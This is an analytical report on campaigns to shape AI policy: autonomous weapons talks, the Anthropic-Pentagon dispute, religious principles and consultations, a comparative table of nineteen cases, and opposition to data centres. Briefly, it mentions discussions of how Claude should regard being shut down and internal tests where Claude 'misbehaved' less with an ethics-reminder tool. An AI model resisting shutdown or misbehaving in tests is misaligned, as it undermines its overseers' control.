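The campaign set out to ban these weapons before they existed, and it is probably too late for that. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike independently had already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not on a large scale. Løvold cites press reports from August of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. The campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (Stop Killer Robots, 2026) describes the deployment of autonomous weapons in Ukraine and, more loosely, "military AI" harming civilians in Iran and Gaza.

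Much of the killing that makes the news involves weapons a treaty might not cover. NPR reported that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, with humans still in control, often from far away. The UN attributes 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026 to drones. According to the Post, the American military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. Under the experts' definition, software that proposes a target isn't an autonomous weapon if an officer orders the strike, even if the officer has only seconds to look. The deleted clause on human review would have dealt with this.

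### The landmine route

When consensus has failed before, campaigners have turned to treaty talks outside the CCW. In 1996 CCW members agreed only to limit landmines, and Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban. Negotiators could adopt the text by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. In November 2006 a CCW review conference agreed only to more expert discussion of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway announced on the closing day that it would start separate talks, and a treaty was ready 18 months later. After the 2026 conference Løvold wrote that states serious about AI weapons would have to negotiate elsewhere too. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had already urged Norway to prepare a parallel process. As of early December, no government seems to have announced one.

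The major military powers might stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the landmine treaty suggests that it could still have an effect. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. Yet more than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, they destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade nearly stopped. *Norms without the Great Powers* (Adam Bower, 2017) argues that the treaty also shaped the conduct of states outside it, including the United States, which hardly used such mines after 1991.

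That effect has partly failed during the war in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in 2025, and that year all three Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided, out of fear of Russia, to leave the landmine treaty they had joined when they felt safer.

Autonomous weapons are also harder to campaign against than landmines. In *How (Not) to Stop the Killer Robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign with earlier ones against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and concluded that it had copied a strategy that suits its subject badly. Inspectors can count and destroy landmines, and photographs of their victims need no explanation. Autonomy is a function that a software update can add to an existing drone, and photographs of the wounded don't show whether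 a human was in control. Rosert and Sauer also thought it unwise to rest the case on machines' inability to tell soldiers from civilians, since engineers might solve that problem. They recommended arguing from human dignity and asking for a positive duty to keep humans in control. The campaign has moved in that direction, although its name and its opponents still suggest that it wants to ban a type of object.

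A separate treaty could start quickly, because 70 CCW members say they are ready to negotiate. At first it would mostly bind countries that don't make these weapons, but it could set a standard for exporters, banks and parts suppliers, and it would define in law what human control requires. A CCW protocol would be more valuable if Russia and the United States accepted one with real limits, but the November conference gave little reason to expect that by 2028. A separate treaty therefore looks better than waiting for a protocol, unless treaty supporters use the next two years to win over hesitant states such as Germany, France and Japan, whose membership would give a separate treaty more weight.

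### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The sharpest dispute over autonomous weapons in 2026 was between Anthropic and the Pentagon, with which it had a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for all lawful uses and gave the company until February 27 to agree. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

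No public evidence seems to link Anthropic's limits to the campaign. Amodei argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, offered to work with the Pentagon on making it more reliable, and said such weapons might prove important for national defence. Stop Killer Robots objects to machines choosing human targets, however reliable they are. Amodei's condition is closer to the Pentagon's 2012 policy than to any of the campaign's proposals. The campaign may still have helped make "fully autonomous weapons" a recognisable category that a company could refuse, but that is much less than causing Anthropic's refusal.

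OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. Under the terms OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes that policy, and Trump ordered it in June to write a new one.

There is better evidence of outside pressure on Google. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founding member of the campaign, organised an open letter from academics supporting them, and the campaign wrote to Google's leaders. Google let the contract lapse and published principles promising not to build AI for weapons. The employees deserve most of the credit, because Google needed to retain them. Google removed the promise in February 2025.

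## What difference have religious bodies made?

The Holy See is a party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), so its diplomats can argue against autonomous weapons when governments negotiate. Few other religious bodies can take part in intergovernmental negotiations on any AI question. Most others publish principles, lobby legislators and, increasingly, talk to AI companies.

### The Rome Call

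The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics, drafted the Rome Call for AI Ethics, probably the best-known set of religious principles on AI. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry endorsed it on February 28, 2020, according to the Holy See Press Office (2024). Signatories commit to six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Pope Francis later set up the RenAIssance foundation to promote it.

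Cisco signed the Rome Call in April 2024. Qualcomm followed on June 13, 2025, according to a news report that Biblioteca Cibeles reposted, and Salesforce signed that October (Rome Call press page). Representatives of the Abrahamic religions signed at the Vatican in 2023, and those of several Eastern religions signed in Hiroshima in July 2024, according to IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*. The Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and a commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate were among the Vatican's partners in Hiroshima (IBM, 2024), so Muslim and Jewish bodies helped run the event as well as sign the text.

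Tech Monitor describes the Rome Call as a "non-legally binding agreement", and it seems to have no procedure for checking whether signatories follow it. It also asked little new of the first companies to sign. Microsoft had published six AI principles in 2018 that were nearly the same as the Call's six. When Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, signed, he said the Call complemented principles his company already had.

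In June 2020, soon after the Rome Call's launch, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell its own to American police until there was a federal law. The Rome Call had named facial recognition as a technology that needed new regulation, but the protests over the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better. Both companies acted during those protests, and IBM described its decision as a stand against racial profiling.

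The Vatican did gain access to the companies. Church officials and executives from firms such as Google and LinkedIn had already been meeting for several years in the "Minerva Dialogues", according to the Catholic News Service report *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, which the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops published. Those contacts help explain why an AI company's co-founder was on stage when Pope Leo presented his encyclical on AI.

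### What Leo XIV asked for

Pope Leo XIV said days after his election in May 2025 that he considered AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. His first encyclical, one of the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching, is called *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"). He signed it on May 15, 2026, and presented it at the Vatican on May 25. The signing date was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII set out what states and employers owed workers during the Industrial Revolution.

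Leo wants AI to be "disarmed". Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* explains that he rejects the assumption that technical power gives its owners a right to govern, not the technology itself. His demands are more specific than the Rome Call's, and he addresses many of them to governments. He wrote that abstract ethics is not enough and called for "robust legal frameworks" and "independent oversight", as Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) reported in *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI*. He also called it "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI systems, and asked developers to slow down.

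| What Leo asks for | Where it stood in early December 2026 | Who had asked before him |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules and independent oversight | The United States had no general AI law, and the EU had postponed most duties for high-risk systems | European rights groups, from 2021 |
| No lethal decisions by AI, and a known chain of command behind strikes | CCW members had agreed to write an instrument that may not be binding | Stop Killer Robots, from 2013 |
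| No systematic sacrifice of jobs for profit | California employers must disclose AI's part in mass layoffs from 2027 | American unions |
| A slower pace of development | No company seems to have slowed down in response | Signatories of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, who wanted a ban on superintelligence |

Others had backed each of these demands before the pope did, so he could claim only part of the credit even if governments adopted them all. He adds an audience of 1.4 billion Catholics, and a legislator who ignores a digital rights group may still want to be seen agreeing with the pope.

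Other religious bodies have mostly addressed their own members. The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, resolved in 2023 that Christians "must proactively engage and shape" new technologies, according to *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints tells members in its handbook that AI can help with learning and teaching but can't replace divine inspiration. Neither passage contains a request for legislation, so no law can be traced to either text. The Catholic Church also published a long doctrinal note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, in January 2025.

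### Did legislators listen?

A month after the release of Pope Leo's encyclical, Anthony Granado, who regularly meets political leaders on behalf of the US bishops, said in National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV's Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, "I would say everyone I talked to is excited about Pope Leo". Jason Adkins, director of Minnesota's Catholic Conference, reported that legislative staffers had asked for the conference's chaplain to lead a study group on the text. Both men have a professional interest in saying that the Church is influential, and neither named a vote that it had changed.

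In 2026, the Minnesota conference supported the Stop Harms From Addictive Social Media Act, which became law and requires parental consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account. It also supported a bill to ban recreational use of AI chatbots by minors, which failed. Adkins says the chatbot bill remains a priority.

The encyclical can't have caused either result, because Minnesota's constitution required the 2026 regular session to end by May 18, a week before Leo presented his text. The social media law may not survive in court, since federal judges struck down similar parental consent laws in Arkansas and Ohio in 2025. It is hard to say how much the conference contributed to the law, because laws of this kind have passed in several states with support from parents' groups.

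The picture in Congress is similar. The bishops call the Kids Online Safety Act a "good start", but the bill is older than Leo's encyclical and still hasn't passed. In November 2025, six months before the encyclical, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require employers to report jobs lost to AI. Granado also saw a turning point in President Trump's executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to models that might pose a security risk, but national security concerns can explain that order without the pope's influence.

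Religious groups have also worked in larger alliances. In 2025, some of them joined the opposition to a federal moratorium on state AI laws, and their side won. The encyclical could not have contributed, because it came out a year later.

Pope Leo's AI encyclical has continued to attract endorsements since June 2026, but news coverage does not seem to have identified any bill that cites it, in Congress or in a state legislature. The Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders on June 2 about what the encyclical meant for AI policy (Desciak 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). By September, Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley had endorsed it (McLellan 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*). That month, the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh wrote in *How Pope Leo's encyclical letter could influence emerging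 global AI regulation* that it "may influence" AI governance by reinforcing existing calls for protections on privacy, labour and transparency.

In its first six months, the encyclical seems to have shaped debate more than law. Lawmakers were also already receptive. In a 2026 University of Pennsylvania study cited by the National Catholic Register, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, so politicians risked little by praising the pope on the subject. The effect could still grow. *Rerum Novarum* influenced labour law mainly over the following decades, through the Catholic unions and political parties that drew on it. If the Minnesota study group leads to a redrafted chatbot bill, that would be a much better sign of influence than Gates's approval.

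### Who advised on Claude's constitution?

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, which describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, research under secretary Emil Michael objected to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution (Business Report, 2026). A religious body that got a sentence into that document could influence conversations with millions of people without having to persuade legislators.

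In late March 2026 about 15 Catholic and Protestant clergy, academics and business people spent two days at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (Bryan, 2026) reports that they discussed how Claude should respond to users who are grieving or thinking of suicide, whether Claude could in some sense be a "child of God", and what attitude it should take to being shut down. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, said in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) that company staff first explained their models in lay terms and the guests then responded. A second meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint participants.

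Participants told Scientific American that the March meeting was meant to help refine the constitution. It can't have shaped the version in force at the time, which Anthropic had published on January 22. Any religious influence on that text must have come from earlier, less visible contacts. Christopher Olah, an Anthropic co-founder, began approaching religious thinkers in autumn 2025, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation. The company says it sought comments from people of different fields and traditions while writing the document. Brendan McGuire, a former technology executive who is now a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, seems to have been one of them. Bryan reports that McGuire had contributed to revisions of the constitution before he attended the March summit.

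Outsiders can't tell how much McGuire or anyone else changed the text, because Anthropic has published only the final version, not the advice or the earlier drafts.

Anthropic has described one result of its talks in some detail. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (May 19, 2026), it reported meeting people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, with scholars who study neuroscience and character formation, the discussion kept returning to mentors who act as a person's outside conscience. Staff then gave Claude a tool it could use mid-task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use the tool just before consequential actions, and misbehaved markedly less often in several internal tests with the tool built into its decision process. Anthropic didn't yet know whether the reminder or just the pause made the difference.

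The best evidence that the talks have affected Claude is fairly thin. It comes from an experiment, and the post doesn't say that Anthropic put the tool into a product. The idea came from a session on neuroscience and character, so it is harder to credit to any church. The post says only that the conversations "might inform" the constitution, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have credited any later change to it to a religious adviser.

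Anthropic's influence on the thinkers it consulted is easier to document than theirs on the company. The New York Times interviewed 20 religious and philosophical thinkers who had taken part in Anthropic's talks. Many had arrived doubting that an AI model could have feelings or awareness. Some remained uneasy, but many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer from Israel, realised over dinner in April that Olah and his colleagues were "relating to it like a conscious being". A participant writing for AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, described staff as visibly pained by users' abuse of Claude. Anthropic appeared to some guests to be quite concerned with protecting Claude, although the company presented the talks as a way of protecting people.

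If religious leaders now tell their congregations that AI models might deserve moral consideration, the meetings will have changed the debate over AI, but on a subject that Anthropic chose. The leaders may be right, but their new views aren't evidence that religious bodies influenced the company.

### Other companies and the Faith-AI Covenant

OpenAI joined Anthropic that spring at the "Faith-AI Covenant", a roundtable in New York. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on issues such as extremism and human trafficking, convened it with groups including the Sikh Coalition, the Baha'i International Community and the Hindu Temple Society of North America. The alliance plans further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who is helping to lead the effort, hopes for a "set of norms or principles"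 that companies will follow. Meta, Google and Amazon have also sent representatives to meet the Vatican, according to ABC News, and Microsoft has been very active in its own religious outreach.

A shared list of norms would be hard to write. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to have her dying father's ventilator switched off. Catholic teaching would let her stop a treatment whose burdens outweigh its benefits. Many Orthodox rabbis would distinguish between not starting a treatment and stopping one, and would object to switching off a ventilator already in use. These answers can't be averaged in a way that would satisfy either tradition. A chatbot could explain both, or ask her which tradition her family follows, but that requires knowledge of particular religions and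 few shared principles.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that treating religion as a rule book suits faiths based on scripture but distorts those that don't see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Participants have noticed the difficulty too. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who attended the New York roundtable, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". When someone at Anthropic's March meeting suggested training Claude to integrate both sides of one moral dilemma, the participant from AI and Faith wondered how anyone could do it.

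### Publicity or advice?

Critics of these meetings suspect that companies are using religion's moral authority and promising nothing in return. Rumman Chowdhury, who was the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called the meetings a distraction at best. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that they start from the assumption that companies will build the technology, when people should be asking whether to build it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Has Added Several More Religions* mocked the attempt to gather every faith's truths in one place.

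The companies had something to gain. Anthropic held its March summit while fighting the Trump administration over military use of Claude. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University, recalled that some guests wondered at first whether the company was looking for political allies, according to *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*, the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' extract from The Washington Post. Two months later Olah spoke beside the pope. Some people took this as papal approval of his company, even though Leo's text attacks the concentration of power in a few private hands. Brian Boyd, who handles relations with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared the appearance to a papal audience with a head of state, which isn't an endorsement. He sees some public relations in the companies' outreach, along with a sense of obligation and some earnest questioning.

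Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing". He found Anthropic's staff sincere, and argues that religious thinkers would soon spot insincerity and that the backlash would be hard to recover from. Sullivan was similarly impressed, and a Baha'i venture capitalist wrote for Religion News Service (2026) that he had thought about a session with the company for weeks. These accounts deserve some weight because several of the guests arrived suspicious and Sullivan could compare Anthropic with other technology companies she had talked to. But the company chose its guests, and many had to sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, so a guest who learned that Anthropic had tested and dropped her advice might not be free to say so.

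Whether company executives are sincere also matters less than Green suggests. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, would rather judge companies by their actions and business incentives than try to work out whether executives mean what they say. Olah came close to agreeing at the Vatican, where he said that every leading AI developer, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". An adviser whose access depends on the company's invitation is badly placed to be one. Green remembers that after the March meeting there was "a question of what do we do with this information".

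Leo favors external regulation because he doesn't think a more moral AI is enough when a few people decide what counts as moral. By that standard, even good advice from the talks can't replace a law. The talks could still be useful if the companies published the recommendations they received and their reasons for accepting or rejecting them, so that the advisers' communities could judge the outcome. Shields's covenant will face the same problem once it has a text. Several large technology companies have already signed one set of religious principles, and in almost seven years nobody seems to have published a check of whether they follow it.

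## Why did some efforts work and others fail?

Signing the Rome Call cost companies very little, and it seems to have changed very little. Hollywood's writers got binding rules on AI within five months of going on strike, while Stop Killer Robots has asked for a treaty for 13 years without getting one. Seven conditions might explain such differences:

- Leverage: the coalition could withhold something the other side needed, such as labour. "Partly" means that the leverage was indirect or that someone else held it, such as a court or an attorney general.
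- Narrow demand: the demand concerned one practice and left the other side another way to reach its goal.
- Existing rule: the coalition wanted to extend or keep a law or contract already in force.
- Industry allies: companies campaigned for the same result.
- Both parties: support crossed party lines, or included a broad majority in the European Parliament or among states.
- Victims: campaigners could point to people who had already suffered harm.
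- Decision rule: it helped if the coalition only had to stop someone else's proposal, and hurt if its own proposal had to get past every veto point. In contract talks the two sides are even, since neither can get a contract without the other.

The table covers 19 of the cases described so far. Attribution refers to the stage reached, and a dash means the condition didn't apply or that the evidence is unclear.

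| Case | Stage reached | Attribution | Leverage | Narrow demand | Existing rule | Industry allies | Both parties | Victims | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' AI clauses | Applied | Strong | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | No | Even |
| Dockworkers' automation terms | Applied | Strong | Yes | No | Yes | No | – | No | Even |
| Character.AI's ban for minors | Applied | Shared | Partly | No | Yes | No | – | Yes | – |
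| Nonprofit control of OpenAI | Applied | Shared | Partly | No | Yes | No | – | No | Helped |
| Illinois's AI therapy law | Applied | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Hurt |
| California's law on insurance denials (SB 1120) | Applied | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | No | – | Yes | Hurt |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Applied | Shared | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hurt |
| California's law on firing by software (SB 947) | Adopted | Strong | Partly | Yes | No | No | – | No | Hurt |
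| Impact assessments in the EU AI Act | Adopted | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Hurt |
| Stopping the US moratorium on state AI laws | Blocked | Shared | No | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Helped |
| Stopping Britain's copyright opt-out | Blocked | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | No | Helped |
| EU ban on live facial recognition | Adopted in a much weaker form | Weak | No | No | No | No | No | No | Hurt |
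| Stopping the EU AI Act's delay | Delay went ahead | Shared | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Helped |
| California's AI therapy bill (SB 903) | Passed, then vetoed | Strong | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Hurt |
| Human drivers in California's trucks | Passed, then vetoed | Strong | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Hurt |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Passed one chamber | Shared | No | No | No | – | Yes | Yes | Hurt |
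| NO FAKES Act | Proposal | Shared | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hurt |
| Autonomous weapons treaty | Agenda | Strong | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Hurt |
| Pope Leo's call for binding rules | Agenda | Weak | No | No | No | No | – | No | – |

In the first eleven rows the coalition got a substantial part of what it wanted. In the last eight it didn't, or hasn't yet.

### Leverage and narrow demands

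All five coalitions with full or partial leverage succeeded, compared with six of the 14 without any. A strike costs the employer money every day until the two sides agree, but it only works if the employer needs the strikers. The Teamsters couldn't put that pressure on most of the companies building driverless trucks. The writers' strike didn't win control over AI training. Advertisers, who faced no strike, accepted stricter limits on synthetic performers than the studios did.

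A coalition can also gain leverage through an institution that has power over a company. OpenAI needed the agreement of California's attorney general, though it needed nothing from EyesOnOpenAI. The parents who sued Character.AI had leverage because their case might go before a jury.

Narrow demands succeeded nearly as often, in eight of nine cases. Only three of the nine broad demands succeeded: the dockworkers' opposition to automation, the call to keep minors off AI companions, and the demands on OpenAI. The coalition had some leverage in each of those three cases. Every successful effort in the table therefore had leverage, a narrow demand or both, while six of the eight failures had neither.

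A narrower bill may have helped California's unions. Governor Newsom vetoed the broad SB 7 and signed the narrower SB 947 a year later, though union pressure on him had also grown in between.

Coalitions that ask for less can win without changing much. A city that finds in its EU impact assessment that software could harm people can still use it, and SB 1120 only extended a rule that insurers already had to follow. A coalition with a long list of wins may just have chosen demands that its opponents could accept.

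Whether a coalition had to stop a proposal or pass its own also mattered, though the pattern is less clear. Three of the four attempts to stop a proposal succeeded. The other failed to stop the delay to the EU AI Act, which governments and most of Parliament wanted. Of the eleven coalitions that had to get their own proposal through every stage where it could be blocked, only five succeeded.

### Conditions that explain less

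Nine cases had support from both parties, but only four of them succeeded. Bipartisan support helped defeat the federal moratorium, but it hasn't produced a general federal AI law, which would require the same people to agree on what the law should say. The campaign on autonomous weapons has even broader support, with 163 countries behind the 2026 resolution, but it still has no treaty because of the consensus rule in Geneva.

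Campaigns with visible victims succeeded about as often as those without, in five of eight cases compared with six of eleven. Families who had suffered harm campaigned for both the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers one specific kind of image, and the Kids Online Safety Act, whose general duty of care still divides the two chambers of Congress. Visible victims seem to get an issue onto the agenda faster than anything else, but they don't settle disputes about wording.

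Only three coalitions clearly had industry allies, which is too few to show much about whether such allies help. Record labels, film studios and OpenAI back the NO FAKES Act, but one senator's objection stopped it in September.

Existing laws can help or hurt a coalition. Doctors and social workers asked legislators to apply licensing laws to software, which made their bills look like small steps. But Newsom vetoed the Teamsters' first truck bill as unnecessary under existing law, and Russia and the United States similarly argue that current law is enough without a weapons treaty.

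Illinois's therapy law and California's SB 903 match on all seven conditions, and both bills passed with at most one vote against them. Governor Pritzker signed the first and Governor Newsom vetoed the second, so the conditions can't explain the difference, and the outcome also depends on who is governor.

### What happened to 98 lobbying fights

Political scientists have tested some of these explanations on a much larger set of cases. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 federal issues for about four years, ranging from trade with China to what Medicaid pays clinical social workers. To avoid studying only famous fights, the researchers drew organisations at random from the disclosure reports that American lobbyists must file, giving the busiest a higher chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had worked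 on most recently. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and they grouped the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of those who wanted the same outcome on an issue.

After two years, policy hadn't changed on 68 of the 98 issues. After four years, it still hadn't changed on 58, while 13 had seen modest change and 27 significant change. Opponents of a proposal usually united to defend the existing policy, but on 22 issues the people who wanted change were also fighting each other.

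Money mattered less than the researchers expected. Depending on how they measured resources, the richer side on an issue won between 45 and 56 percent of the time. According to their synopsis of the book, resources explain less than five percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. One reason is that a rich group's campaign tends to bring out rich opponents. Another is that alliances mix rich and poor members, as when telephone companies recruited consumer groups to help fight a telephone tax. Wealthy interests may also have got much of what they wanted in earlier rounds, so existing law already favours them.

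Money did help the defenders of existing policy. With other factors held constant, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources relative to their opponents raised their estimated chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 percent. For sides seeking change, the same move raised the chance from 17 to 32 percent. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) argues that total spending on the two sides may cancel out while the positions of a few entrenched groups at the top still affect which policies the government adopts.

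The president had more influence than any lobby. Significant change followed within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration wanted change, compared with one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Newsom's influence in the California cases looks similar, on a smaller scale. The fight over state AI laws fits this pattern less well, since the attempt to override them in late 2025 failed despite President Trump's endorsement.

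Unions did worse in the study than they have in California. Business beat unions on nine of the 11 issues where they opposed each other. Citizens' groups allied with unions or professional associations did better, winning on seven of 16 issues. California's unions dealt with a Democratic legislature and a governor who may want their support, advantages that unions in Washington didn't have around 2000.

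The study also suggests that campaigns need time. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the researchers' first two-year period and continued after it, for at least six years in all. Most American AI campaigns are younger than that, so some of the campaigns listed as failures in the table may not be over. Baumgartner and colleagues call the search for a single factor that predicts policy change "a fool's errand". Their sample also undercounts fights in courts and agencies, where several of the AI cases took place.

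### Campaigns that cross borders

Stop Killer Robots has to persuade many governments, so lobbying in Washington is a poor model for it. Keck and Sikkink (1998) studied networks of activists in different countries who share values and use each other's access to governments. They distinguish several stages of influence: getting an issue noticed, changing what states say, changing procedures, changing policy, and changing behaviour. Stop Killer Robots has reached the third stage, changing procedures. Many governments now say they want binding rules, and experts meet on the subject every year, but no major military power has accepted a limit because of the campaign.

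They also argue that such networks do best when they campaign against bodily harm to vulnerable people and can explain briefly and clearly who caused it. A landmine that maims a child fits that description, but a killing by an autonomous drone doesn't, because it is harder to say who is responsible.

The target also has to be vulnerable, either because it needs something from outsiders or because its conduct contradicts its promises. Russia and the United States need little from Austria or the campaign. Companies that have signed religious or ethical principles are more vulnerable to charges of breaking their promises, but campaigners have barely used this against them.

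There is still little research on AI campaigns as a group. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that non-governmental organisations were well placed to shape AI regulation around late 2022 but have since lost influence, because governments and companies withdrew from the forums where they had all set the agenda together. That may be true of international principles, but it doesn't fit the American cases well, since most of the successes there came in 2024 or later, through legislatures, contracts and courts.

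### A test on data centres

Local opposition to data centres, the buildings full of servers that train and run AI models, is a useful test because no row in the table is based on it. The opponents are mostly residents. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters worry about water, electricity, noise, land and the pressure on local utilities.

The pattern in the table suggests that coalitions opposing development should win locally and struggle at the state and national levels. A developer usually needs a permit or a zoning change from the residents' own council. Refusing one site is a narrow demand, because the company can build elsewhere. Residents can also rely on existing zoning law, so they only have to stop a change. Supporters of a statewide or national ban have a much broader demand and must pass a new law to get it.

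| Period | Counted by | What it counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

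The 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026), the first-quarter 2026 figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), the second-quarter figures from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and the latest from McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Relae counted only projects that stopped, and it found just seven in the same quarter of 2025, so the drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition collapsed. Delays are much more common than cancellations. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database. Data Center Watch belongs to an AI intelligence company, 10a Labs, and sells detailed reports on these disputes, so it has some incentive to make them look important.

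Relae's breakdown fits the prediction. Local governments stopped 11 of the 16 projects, seven by formal denial and four by zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Some councils now act before anyone proposes a project. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an Arkansas county that imposed a moratorium until 2031 and an Alabama town that paused data centres for six months, though neither had a pending proposal.

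Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local votes on November 3, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 others, including four attempts to rezone land in Wilmington, Ohio. Nine of the 40 votes were advisory and not binding. The one vote that went the other way was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

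Opponents have done less well with states. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, then signed the first, a one-year moratorium, by executive order in July. News 12's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) reports that the order covers hyperscale centres, the largest kind. The state will use the year to write guidelines protecting residents and the environment, according to CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*. A governor who acts alone avoids the stages at which a legislature can block a bill, which is consistent with Baumgartner and colleagues' findings on presidents. Nationally, Trump has said that communities refusing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor" (quoted in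 Uko, 2026, *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects*).

Local opposition did not stop a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, where construction began weeks after residents voted against it, Fortune reported. Developers elsewhere have begun to challenge refusals in court and have won some cases, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*. A council's power to refuse a project depends on state law, and developers with billions at stake can afford to test that law.

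Local wins also haven't stopped the industry from growing. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent of capacity in the main markets vacant. Some of the blocked projects have probably moved to places that wanted them or didn't organise against them in time. The opposition may be growing more slowly than its headlines suggest. Fortune (2026) put the number of opposition groups at 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 after the first quarter of 2026, but Data Center Watch found only ten more by the end of the second quarter.

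### How far to trust the pattern

Nineteen cases are too few to separate the effects of seven conditions that often occur together, and they aren't a random sample. Of the 15 coalitions in the table that wanted a new rule, eight got a substantial part of it, whereas policy changed on 40 of the 98 issues in the random sample. The more likely explanation for this difference is that campaigns that fail early never become well known, though AI campaigns may be unusually effective.

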